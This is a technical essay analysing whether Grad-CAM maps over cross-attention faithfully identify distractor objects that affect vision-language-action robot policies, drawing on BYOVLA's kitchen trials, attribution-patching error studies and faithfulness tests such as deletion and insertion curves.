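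### One trial in detail

Hancock and colleagues illustrate each method with a heatmap, an edited image and the resulting movement. The probe flagged the towel, the orange and the donut but not the knife or the cup. After the software painted over the three flagged objects, the arm picked up the carrot and put it on the plate.

Painting over all five objects led to a failure. The Grad-CAM baseline also failed, with the arm closing its gripper too early. According to the caption, the map missed Octo's sensitivity to most of the irrelevant objects.

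The movements may not come from matching trials. The manuscript on Hancock's website has a stray note beside this figure that reads "Trial 6 for gradcam, Trial 2 for us". If the note describes the published figure, the carrot may have started in a slightly different place for each method. Octo also samples its actions at random and fails in a third of trials even without distractors, so one success and one failure are weak evidence. The heatmaps are better evidence, because moving the carrot a few centimetres is unlikely to explain why a map leaves most of the sensitive objects dark.

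### From a failed grasp to a missed region

Hancock and colleagues also infer from the success rates that Grad-CAM missed some of the regions relevant to Octo's output. If it had found them all, they reason, the success rate would have approached 67%, which did not happen.

The baseline that painted over everything undermines this argument. It covered every object the probe could have flagged, since the probe only tests objects on GPT-4o's list, yet its success rate was still below 67%. A method can therefore find every distractor that matters and still fail because it also removes harmless ones. The low success rate shows that Grad-CAM selected objects poorly, but not whether it selected too few or too many.

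The Grad-CAM heatmaps missed most of the objects to which the probe found Octo sensitive. This comparison treats the probe as correct, which is reasonable here because painting over the objects it flagged restored Octo's success. The probe tested each object separately, while the robot trials tested removing the flagged objects together.

Even so, a selection that misses distractors doesn't necessarily come from a map that misses them. The top-quarter rule compares every pixel with the highest score in the image, and the highest score may belong to the carrot. In an invented example, the map gives these average scores:

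| Region | Map score | Passes the cutoff of 0.75? | Painted over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 1.0 | Yes | No, the task needs it |
| Towel | 0.6 | No | No |
| Donut | 0.5 | No | No |
| Knife | 0.1 | No | No |
| Empty counter | 0 | No | No |

The distractors are ranked sensibly in this map, with the towel and donut scoring far above the knife. But the software edits nothing, so Octo performs as badly as it would without help. With a cutoff of 0.4, the software would have removed the towel and donut and kept the knife. The more strongly the policy responds to the carrot, the harder it is for any distractor to pass the cutoff.

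Smoothing the map before applying the cutoff could make this worse for small objects, because it dims an isolated bright patch on a donut more than a broad bright area on a towel.

The probe avoids both problems because it measures each region separately in millimetres and compares the reading with a fixed threshold. A fairer test of the map would compute one score per object and compare the ranking with the probe's readings. If the towel, orange and donut ranked above the knife and cup, the misses would be due to the cutoff; otherwise, they would be due to the map itself.

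### Effects of the painting

Inpainting itself could lower the success rate, whichever method chose the regions. Hancock and colleagues suspect that it did when the software painted over every irrelevant object. Octo's training images often contain such objects, so a kitchen without them may resemble those images less than a cluttered one does.

A later simulation supports this suspicion. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) tested a method that paints over distractors without checking whether the policy is sensitive to them. They applied it to two newer policies, π0 and GR00T, with up to 18 distractors and 200 episodes per result. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, the policies did consistently worse with the distractors painted over than with them left in. The policies also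 did slightly better with a moderate number of distractors than with none. Song and colleagues suggest that some clutter makes the scene look more like the training data, and that painting over objects can distort the scene's geometry.

How the selected regions are filled also matters. In another task, π0 had to put a spoon on a towel among 18 objects that resembled the spoon. It succeeded in 43% of episodes without inpainting and 77.5% with it. Filling the same regions with their average colour raised success to only 56.5%. Since the regions were the same, the 21-point difference comes entirely from how they were filled.

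Inpainting artefacts are a weaker explanation for the gap between Grad-CAM and the probe. Both methods used the same inpainting software, and in the illustrated trial the Grad-CAM map missed most of the objects that the probe flagged. Fewer edits should normally leave fewer artefacts. Artefacts could still matter if Grad-CAM tended to flag objects that were hard to erase cleanly, such as one close to the carrot.

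Taking the objects off the counter would avoid the need for inpainting. In *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026), the robot does this before it starts the task. A vision-language model looks at recordings of earlier attempts, works out which sets of objects the policy can handle, and has the robot remove only the others. Success rose by an average of 40 percentage points across three real-world tasks with the policies SmolVLA and π0.5. *StageCraft* did not test Grad-CAM, but the objects Grad-CAM marked could be removed in the same way. If the arm still failed, inpainting could not be the reason.

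### How much 30 trials can show

A success rate of 67% in 30 trials means 20 successes, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two methods is about 24 points.

The drop in Octo's success rate with distractors is unlikely to be due to chance. If Octo succeeded in 8 of 30 trials with distractors and 20 of 30 without, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such counts, gives a probability of about 0.4% for a gap at least that large by chance.

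The comparison between Grad-CAM and the probe is harder to judge because Hancock and colleagues plot the success rates as bars and say in the text only that Grad-CAM did not retain the normal rate. If the probe led to 20 successes, the same test would separate the two methods at the usual 5% level only if Grad-CAM led to 11 or fewer. With 12 successes, or 40%, chance could still plausibly explain the entire difference.

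Two of the three researchers behind BYOVLA later worked on this problem. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that lets experimenters stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or add trials up to a preset limit, without raising the risk of a false positive. One of its examples is again a robot placing a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. The same policy succeeded in 68% of trials when two random distractors appeared in 20% of them, and in 59% when they appeared in 40%. If distractors lower the success rate by 40 points when present, adding them to another 20% of trials should lower the average by 8 points, close to the 9 observed. But even with 100 trials per mix, the difference was not statistically significant under their test or the two established tests they tried. The same was true when they compared two policies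 with success rates of 68% and 76%.

These margins apply only to repeated trials in the same scene. Hancock and colleagues kept the camera and the distractors in the same place and moved only the carrot, by a few centimetres. Octo's first image was therefore almost the same in all 30 trials, and presumably the Grad-CAM map was too. The trials give a fair estimate of how often the arm succeeds with this arrangement of objects, but they provide little more than one observation of which objects the map marks.

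Snyder and colleagues chose the distractors and their positions at random in each trial that had distractors, and this approach would suit a test of Grad-CAM much better. The experimenter could then count how often the map marks a towel that affects the actions, in different positions and next to different objects. A baseline that paints over randomly chosen irrelevant objects would also help. In the illustrated trial, three of the five objects affected Octo, so picking one at random would find an object that affected it 60% of the time. A map that marks one correct distractor there may be no better than guessing.

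### One map of one policy

The experiment gives good reason not to treat this map as a complete list of what Octo's actions depend on. One clear counterexample is enough, and the towel, orange and donut scene is one if the map itself failed and not only the cutoff. An engineer who used the same map and cutoff to decide which objects were safe to leave on the counter would have chosen wrongly.

The experiment doesn't show how often Grad-CAM on cross-attention misses distractors, or whether better settings would have found them. Hancock and colleagues report robot trials only for layer 6 and don't state the target scalar, and changing either could have changed which objects the map marked. The version of Grad-CAM that Kube and colleagues applied to Octo's convolutional layers might also reveal an object whose influence bypasses the instruction, but nobody used it to choose distractors in these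 trials. The probe's success isn't evidence against these alternatives, because it shows only that the information was available from running the policy again.

The kitchen trials with OpenVLA had no Grad-CAM baseline, so they don't add to the evidence about Grad-CAM. Hancock and colleagues describe the method as model-specific and tested it only with Octo. OpenVLA's task was to put an eggplant in a pot, and the distractors were three silver lids, olive oil, black pepper, grapes and a pink plate. It succeeded every time without the distractors, and its success rate fell by 40% with them.

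BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 points of this loss, and so did painting over everything on GPT-4o's list. GPT-4o often left the lids off that list, and when it did, neither method could remove them. A Grad-CAM baseline here would probably have revealed little about the map, because even a perfect map could not have led to the removal of unlisted lids, and selecting objects by sensitivity had no clear advantage over removing everything on the list.

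## Why a map can leave out a region the action depends on

The cutoff in the Octo experiment may explain some of the missed distractors, but a Grad-CAM map can give an object a low score even without a cutoff. The score covers only one set of attention weights in one layer, so it can miss an object that affects the action through another part of the network. It also relies on a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes and may not predict the effect of large ones.

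### Attention that moves to other patches

If an experimenter stops a word from attending to the towel, the softmax divides the towel's share of the attention among the remaining tokens. The product of weight and gradient leaves this out, because it holds every other weight fixed.

The difference is easy to derive for one word in one head. Let patch $j$ have attention weight $A_j$ and value vector $v_j$, and let $o=\sum_k A_kv_k$ be the head's output. Masking the patch sets its weight to zero and divides all the other weights by $1-A_j$, so the new output is

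$$o'=\frac{o-A_jv_j}{1-A_j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad o-o'=\frac{A_j}{1-A_j}\left(v_j-o\right)$$

Write $g=\partial y/\partial o$ for the gradient of the target scalar. If the rest of the network is roughly linear, masking the patch lowers $y$ by

$$\Delta_j=\frac{A_j}{1-A_j}\;g\cdot\left(v_j-o\right)$$

The Grad-CAM score, $A_j\,g\cdot v_j$, depends on the patch's value vector, but the effect of masking depends on how that vector differs from the head's current output.

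Suppose a word attends equally to a towel and a carrot, and $y$ is a sideways displacement in millimetres:

| Patch | Attention | $g\cdot v$ | Grad-CAM score | Change in $y$ when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 mm |
| Carrot | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 mm |

Masking either the carrot patch or the towel patch moves the gripper by 1 mm, but the towel is completely dark on the map. Although the towel's value vector contributes nothing to $y$, the towel takes half the attention that would otherwise go to the carrot. A distractor can therefore change a policy's action just by taking attention away from other patches.

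The towel's score of zero also depends on an arbitrary offset. If we subtract a vector $c$ with $g\cdot c=1$ from both value vectors and add $c$ back to the head's output, the network behaves exactly as before on every image, because the weights sum to 1. The Grad-CAM scores become −0.5 for the towel and 0.5 for the carrot, but the effects of masking do not change. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) showed the same weakness at a network's input in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. When they added a constant to the input and adjusted the network's bias to cancel it, several attribution methods gave different maps for the same behaviour.

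An engineer can correct for renormalisation without another backward pass. The gradient for each weight, $G_j$, equals $g\cdot v_j$, so the stored weights and gradients already contain everything the formula needs:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{A_j}{1-A_j}\left(G_j-\sum_kA_kG_k\right)$$

The sum must cover every token the word attends to, including other words if the model uses a joint sequence. In the earlier example with three patches, the corrected scores are −0.94 for the carrot, 0.64 for the towel and −0.19 for the plate. The carrot scored 0.34 in the map but now has the largest effect, with the opposite sign.

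The same formula works for a whole object if $A_j$ is the total attention to its patches and $v_j$ is the attention-weighted average of their values. But it predicts the effect of masking attention, which differs from blurring the object. A blurred towel's patches still have keys and values, and they may still receive much of the attention they did before. The formula also applies only if patches supply the keys, which Octo's mask may rule out for the instruction–image block.

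### Changes too large for a gradient

Multiplying an activation by its gradient gives its exact contribution to the output only if everything after that activation is linear. Draelos and Carin's guarantee for HiResCAM depends on this condition. In the networks it covers, the class score is a weighted sum of the last convolutional activations plus a constant, so each product of activation and gradient is one term in that sum. The guarantee does not apply to layer 6 of Octo, because six more transformer layers and a diffusion head follow it.

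Researchers who study language models have measured how badly gradients can fail in transformers. They compare two ways of estimating what an internal component does, activation patching and attribution patching, neither of which involves image patches. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with its value from another input and runs the rest of the network again. Attribution patching estimates the effect of that replacement by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient.

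Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of component that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. One involves saturated attention, where the gradient is small because the softmax weight follows an S-shaped curve as a single score changes, and that curve is almost flat near 0 and 1. Suppose a token in a later layer gives the towel 99.9% of its attention, and removing what the towel passed on in layer 6 would lower the score by 10. The weight would drop to about 4%, but the gradient at the current point predicts a fall of only one percentage point.

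According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, the required change is about 6.9, far beyond the range in which a local gradient is accurate.

Grad-CAM on attention weights avoids the problem in its own layer, because it takes the gradient after that layer's softmax, but the softmaxes of later layers can still hide a region. Kramár and colleagues' repair recomputes the attention weights after the replacement and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For a masked image patch, this gives exactly the corrected score derived above. In their tests on the language model Pythia-12B, many of the wrongly dismissed components were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention a lot, and the repair removed many of these errors.

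The other kind comes from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a towel patch pushes the gripper 10 mm to the left through one route and 9 mm to the right through another, for a net effect of 1 mm to the left. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated net effect is only 0.1 mm, and the towel looks a tenth as important as it is. To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer, or 12 for Octo.

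Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in gradient estimates for 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. An attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

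Most of this error came from the network after the component. Zhang and Wang approximate it with a second-order term:

$$\text{true effect}\approx\nabla y\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $y$. On one GPT-2 task, adding this term reduced the error from 18% to 12%. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3%, but required ten backward passes per component. For five objects on a kitchen counter, blurring each object and running the policy again gives the true effect with less computation.

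The gradient may also change when the output does not. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier's label stayed the same, but its attribution maps changed substantially. They searched for alterations that had this effect, so ordinary camera noise may change the maps less.

### Regions that matter only together

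Some pairs of regions are redundant, so removing either one has no effect but removing both does. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention produces this pattern. In its example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two positions moves all the attention to the other, and the output stays at 1. Masking both moves it to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

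The ordinary Grad-CAM score handles this example well, giving 0.5 to each of the redundant positions. The corrected score gives 0 to both, because it predicts the effect of masking one position at a time. Correcting for renormalisation therefore fixes the case of the competing towel but can leave a pair of identical donuts off the map.

Redundancy also affects ordinary Grad-CAM through later layers. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to an attention score nearly vanishes when all positions with substantial attention have the same effect on the output. A map from layer 6 depends on gradients that pass through the attention scores of the next six layers, and each of these layers can suppress part of a region's influence.

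The pattern seems to be common. Edin and colleagues searched the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models and found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose to make the cases countable. Nobody has published a comparable count for a robot policy.

The proposed remedy, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass and makes two other changes to the gradients. It scored 2.13 on a benchmark that tests whether the components a method selects reproduce the model's behaviour, against 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method tested on every task. But in a separate test of input words, removing the softmax change usually made less difference than removing either of the other two, so redundancy in attention probably explains only part of the gain.

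Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because they measured the effect of replacing one component at a time, while GIM estimates the effect of changing several together. An engineer deciding whether to remove one towel needs the single-component estimate, but the joint estimate is more useful for clearing the whole counter.

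BYOVLA's sensitivity probe has the same limitation because it blurs one object at a time. If either of two donuts were enough to disturb Octo, blurring just one of them would show no effect, and the software would leave both in place.

### Routes outside the chosen attention block

A patch can also influence the action through later layers, or through tokens that attend to the image directly, such as Octo's readout token and the action tokens of newer policies. If the towel shifts the gripper by 0.2 mm through the instruction–image block in layer 6 and by 3 mm through the readout token, even a perfect map of that block would reflect only the 0.2 mm shift.

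Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, tested how much these routes matter by closing them. They set selected attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that one group of tokens could not read from another, and then ran the policy through complete tasks. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites, with 200 episodes per suite. These are π0.5's success rates with each route closed in all layers:

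| Attention blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Between image and instruction | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| From action tokens to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Both of the above | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| From action tokens to image | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second row matters most for Grad-CAM because it removes attention between image and instruction, so a map of that attention would be blank. π0.5 still completed 77.0% of the Spatial episodes and 71.5% of the Object episodes. When Shi and colleagues also stopped the action tokens from reading the image, success fell to zero in every suite, so the policy did need the image. In the Spatial and Object suites, most of what it needed from the image could reach the actions without passing through the image-instruction attention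 that a word-to-patch map shows.

Visual information can reach the actions by different routes in different policies, so a map that suits one policy can be wrong for another. OpenVLA's average success rate across the suites was 70.5% with no attention blocked, 23.4% when action tokens could not attend to the image, and zero when they could not attend to the text prompt. Much of the visual information that OpenVLA's actions depend on may therefore travel through the prompt tokens, and a map built only from action-to-image attention would leave some of it out.

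The choice of layer also matters. In π0.5, blocking the route from action tokens to the image just around the most vulnerable layer reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4%. A map taken from a single layer elsewhere could easily leave out a route the policy needs. OpenVLA was vulnerable across a wider range of layers.

These experiments can exaggerate how much a policy needs a particular attention route. On LIBERO-10, blocking attention between image and instruction reduced π0.5's success rate to zero, but the rate rose to 71.5% when the action tokens were also blocked from attending to the text. The policy could evidently do most of these tasks without attention between image and instruction. Text tokens computed without access to the image probably disrupted the action tokens that attended to them.

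Renormalisation may contribute too. Hiding the instruction's words from π0.5's action tokens lowered success on LIBERO-10 by 7.5 percentage points, while hiding two formatting tokens, a start marker and a newline, lowered it by 36. Those two tokens may hold information gathered from elsewhere, or they may be attention sinks whose share of attention is redistributed to other tokens once they are masked. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under such interventions with the failures a policy has in ordinary use.

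They also edited the images. Filling in the gripper with the background colour lowered π0.5's average success by 53 percentage points, and doing the same to the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's by 69. The instructions do not mention the gripper or the arm, so a map that starts from the instruction's words would not necessarily mark them. Painting the gripper black instead lowered π0.5's success by only 7 points, perhaps because the gripper's outline remained visible.

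### When the scene already identifies the task

A map between instruction and image can explain little if the policy hardly uses the instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, investigated this in five VLAs and one policy without language input, over more than 394,000 episodes. They replaced the instruction with an empty prompt or one that named the wrong object. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, had these success rates alongside two other policies:

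| Policy and suite | Correct prompt | Empty prompt | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| X-VLA, Object | 100% | 60% | 60–90% |
| X-VLA, Goal | 94% | 10% | 4–10% |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5, Goal | 97% | 0% | 0% |

In the Goal suite, several tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them, while in the Object suite the scene is often enough to identify the task. An attention map between words and patches is therefore more likely to be informative in a scene with several possible tasks than in one where the policy has always done the same task.

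The results for π0.5 are less clear. Its success rate on the Goal suite with an empty prompt is 80% in one table and 0% in another. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention between image and instruction, π0.5 succeeded 11.5% of the time on that suite, which suggests that it needs the instruction there.

Grant and colleagues mainly used activation injection, in which they recorded a policy's internal activations in one episode and inserted them into another. With an empty prompt, π0.5's actions had a cosine similarity of 0.775 to its normal actions, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting activations from an episode with the correct prompt raised this to 0.997 when they replaced one layer and 0.999 for all layers. The success rate recovered to 73–77%.

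They conclude that the visual pathway dominates. But activations recorded under the correct prompt also contain information from that prompt, particularly in π0.5, where image and text tokens attend to each other. The recovery could therefore come from restoring the instruction as much as from restoring the image. Shi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about which route the policy uses because it blocks one route at a time.

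When activations from a different task were injected into π0.5, it completed the task in front of it in only 2.6% of 1,968 pairs of episodes. In 99.6% of the pairs, its movement was closer to the movement in the recorded episode, and the arm reached for places where objects had been in that episode. Movement was also closer to the recorded episode in 99.8% of pairs for X-VLA, 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. The activations evidently carry movements tied to particular positions. A map that shows which object a word refers to doesn't show where such a movement came from.

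A linear classifier also identified the prompt type from π0.5's activations with 99.3% accuracy, although changing the prompt had little measured effect on success.

### Patches that hold information from elsewhere

Because tokens mix as they pass through the layers, a map can mark the patch where information is stored and leave the region it came from dark. Suppose a piece of wall next to the towel has collected information from it, so that three quarters of the wall patch's contribution to the action originated at the towel:

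| Region | Score on the map | Score by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Towel | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The towel ranks last on the map but second when regions are ranked by where the information behind the action originated, so an engineer who trusted the map would repaint the wall and leave the towel on the counter.

Wall and colleagues warn about this mixing but do not measure it, though the knockouts give indirect evidence of it. When OpenVLA's action tokens had no access to the image, the policy still succeeded in 44% of Spatial episodes. It never succeeded when the prompt tokens had no access either, so the prompt tokens must have held visual information.

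In π0.5, information moves in the other direction, from text to image tokens. On the Goal suite, success stayed at 96.5% when action tokens could not attend to the text, but fell to 10.5% when image tokens could not attend to it either, so the image tokens must have been carrying the instruction. These results show mixing between text and image. Mixing between patches, which would hide the towel from the map, works through the same attention mechanism but needs a separate test. One option is to blur the towel and measure how much the vectors at other patches change.

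### Maps that cover only part of an object

*Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) used cross-attention to outline named objects in photographs. Raw attention covered too much of the picture, while Grad-CAM with a caption-matching score as the target covered too little. For "elephant", Grad-CAM marked mainly the head.

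To recover the rest, they removed the ten brightest patches, ran the model again and computed a new map. With the head gone, the model had to rely on less distinctive parts of the animal. They repeated this for three rounds and added up the maps.

The elephant's body could be dark in the first map for two reasons. The matching score may not have depended on the body, so the map was faithful and only the outline was incomplete. Or the body may have been redundant while the head was visible, like the second of two identical donuts. The later rounds show that the model can use the body, which fits the second explanation. But Luo and colleagues judged their maps by how well they matched outlines drawn by people, and did not test whether the first map was faithful.

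The procedure could help with distractors. An engineer could blur the irrelevant object with the highest values on the map, recompute the map and check whether another object is now highlighted. The carrot would have to stay visible throughout, because removing it changes the task.

### Sanity checks and their limits

The best-known general test of attribution methods checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in a single layer. If the map hardly changes, it is of little use for finding faults in the trained network. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second test from the same work, which compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled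 labels. Both tests measure the change in the map with rank correlation and two measures of image similarity.

In Draelos and Carin's summary of the results, Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a more detailed gradient map, still produced convincing pictures after the weights were randomised. Passing the test rules out one serious fault, but a map can change completely with the weights and still omit the towel. The test had the same limitation when Kube and colleagues ran it on Octo.

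A failed test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. In many photographs, one object fills the frame, so maps from trained and random networks may look alike because both follow its edges. The researchers built images containing two objects and trained networks to label one of them. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these images.

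*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the method of randomisation matters too. In its image tests, every method that leaves backpropagation unmodified produced maps that changed when the model's weights were randomised. Cross-attention Grad-CAM belongs to that group because it multiplies attention weights by ordinary gradients, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fail the check.

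### Whether attention counts as an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that classify text. They found that the attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different weights that left a network's prediction almost unchanged, so they argued that the original weights could not be the reason for the prediction.

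Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example, with the rest of the network held fixed. A trained network has to produce its weights by one rule that works for every input. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. These weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

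Grad-CAM partly answers the original objection that raw attention didn't match the gradients, because it combines the two, but some ambiguity remains. If the towel and the carrot have identical value vectors, moving the attention from an even split to 90% on the towel leaves the head's output unchanged, but the towel's Grad-CAM score becomes nine times the carrot's. The weights accurately describe where the head attended, but they don't establish which object's removal would change the action.

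Gradient estimates are often right. On one of Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 tasks, attribution patching identified 95% of the 20 most important attention heads, and the correlations between its overall rankings and the true ones ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching outperformed every other fast approximation they tried. They recommend using it to decide which components to test first, then measuring those components' effects directly.

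This works well for finding a few strong influences but less well for deciding that an object is harmless, since a distractor that the gradient missed will be among the last tested. Kramár and colleagues address this by replacing random groups of low-ranked components together, which gives a statistical bound on the size of any effect still missing. With five irrelevant objects on a kitchen counter, the engineer can test them all.

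## Measuring whether a map is faithful to a policy

An experimenter can test a map by changing something in the scene and checking whether the policy responds as the map implies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this for agents that had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Other researchers have since developed scores for ranking maps, and in 2026 several teams applied such tests to VLAs. Only some of these tests include Grad-CAM or a closely related method, and none evaluates an instruction–image map from a robot arm's policy.

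### Tests on game-playing agents

Atrey and colleagues first looked at how other researchers used saliency maps (another name for attribution maps). In 11 papers, they found 46 cases where researchers relied on such a map to make a claim about an agent. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

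To test such claims, they used a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter change the game's state. The game then redraws the screen, so the agent receives a normal frame instead of one with a blurred or blank patch.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular explanation of how agents play is that they learn to aim for tunnels, which are gaps through the wall of bricks that let the ball reach the top rows. Atrey and colleagues found that this explanation doesn't hold for tunnels in general. They started with a map that was bright on the tunnel, which appeared to support the explanation, and then shifted the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. The tunnel became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The maps may still have been faithful, since the agent could depend on a tunnel in one place and ignore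 the same tunnel in another.

The result was different in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the map highlighted the on-screen score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random values. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright on the map as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but not which changes would reduce its reward the most.

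In a third test, people thought enemies close to the player were brighter than distant ones. But when the enemies were moved, brightness had almost no correlation with distance (between −0.06 and 0.04).

Two of the three kinds of map in these tests came from blurring or masking parts of the screen and running the agent again, so people can read too much into perturbation maps too. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to find hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

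### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores that check a map's ranking of pixels without any interpretation of what the bright regions mean. For an image classifier, the deletion score works as follows:

1. Rank all pixels by their value on the map.
2. Run the classifier on the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
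4. Continue with the next pixels in the ranking until none are left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better, as in Chefer and colleagues' removal tests. The insertion score, for which a larger area is better, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different fill for each test. Blurring a small region does little in the deletion test, because a good classifier can often guess the missing detail from its surroundings. In the insertion test, pasting sharp-edged regions onto a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval patch that looks like a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem.

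Their own mapping method, RISE, hides many random parts of the image at once. It then averages the random masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. They compared it with Grad-CAM and with a sliding window, which hides one square at a time, on the classifier ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
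| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Grad-CAM did worse than one perturbation method and better than the other. These figures come from a convolutional classifier, but they show that rerunning the network to make a map doesn't by itself make the map more faithful. The size of the hidden regions and which regions are hidden together also matter.

A policy has no class probability, but an experimenter can record how far the action moves from the original one. The curve then rises as regions disappear, and a larger area is better. Suppose that removing the carrot shifts the action by 6 mm, removing the towel shifts it by 4 mm in the same direction, and the knife and cup have no effect:

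| Order of removal | Shift after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot, towel, knife, cup | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Carrot, knife, cup, towel | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 5.75 |
| Average of random orders | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 5.00 |

The second map ranks the towel last but still scores better than a random order because it ranks the carrot highly. An engineer looking for distractors should therefore leave the carrot out of the test. With only the three irrelevant objects, the areas are 3.33 for the first map, 0.67 for the second and 2.00 for a random order, so the second map now scores below random for ranking the towel last.

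Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. Deletion favours maps that pick out a few decisive regions, while insertion favours more spread-out maps that also restore secondary information. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) likewise found that insertion tended to favour broader maps, and avoided using it as the only criterion. For distractors, deletion is closer to the practical question of what happens when an object disappears from an otherwise normal scene.

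Neither score measures how the network reached its output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that an edited image may produce the expected output through a different internal pathway from the original. A high insertion score therefore shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output, but not that the network normally relied on them.

### When the policy reacts to the edit

The main objection to all these tests is that the edited images lie outside the training data. If covering the towel with a grey rectangle changes the action, the policy may have depended on the towel, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar rectangle. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) describes this ambiguity and cites an argument that some methods score well because the regions they mark produce especially disruptive artefacts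 when edited. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) gives an example in which replacing part of an unimportant background with random values lowered a classifier's prediction.

Retraining is the most thorough way to make the edits familiar to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the pixels a map ranks highest from the dataset's images, trains a new network on the edited images and measures its accuracy. But this needs five training runs for each method and level of removal, which is impractical for a large robot policy. It also tests what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while the engineer wants to know what the existing policy uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the resulting scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

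*Feature Perturbation Augmentation* instead proposes adding edited images to the original training set. This takes less compute, but it helps only people who train the policy themselves.

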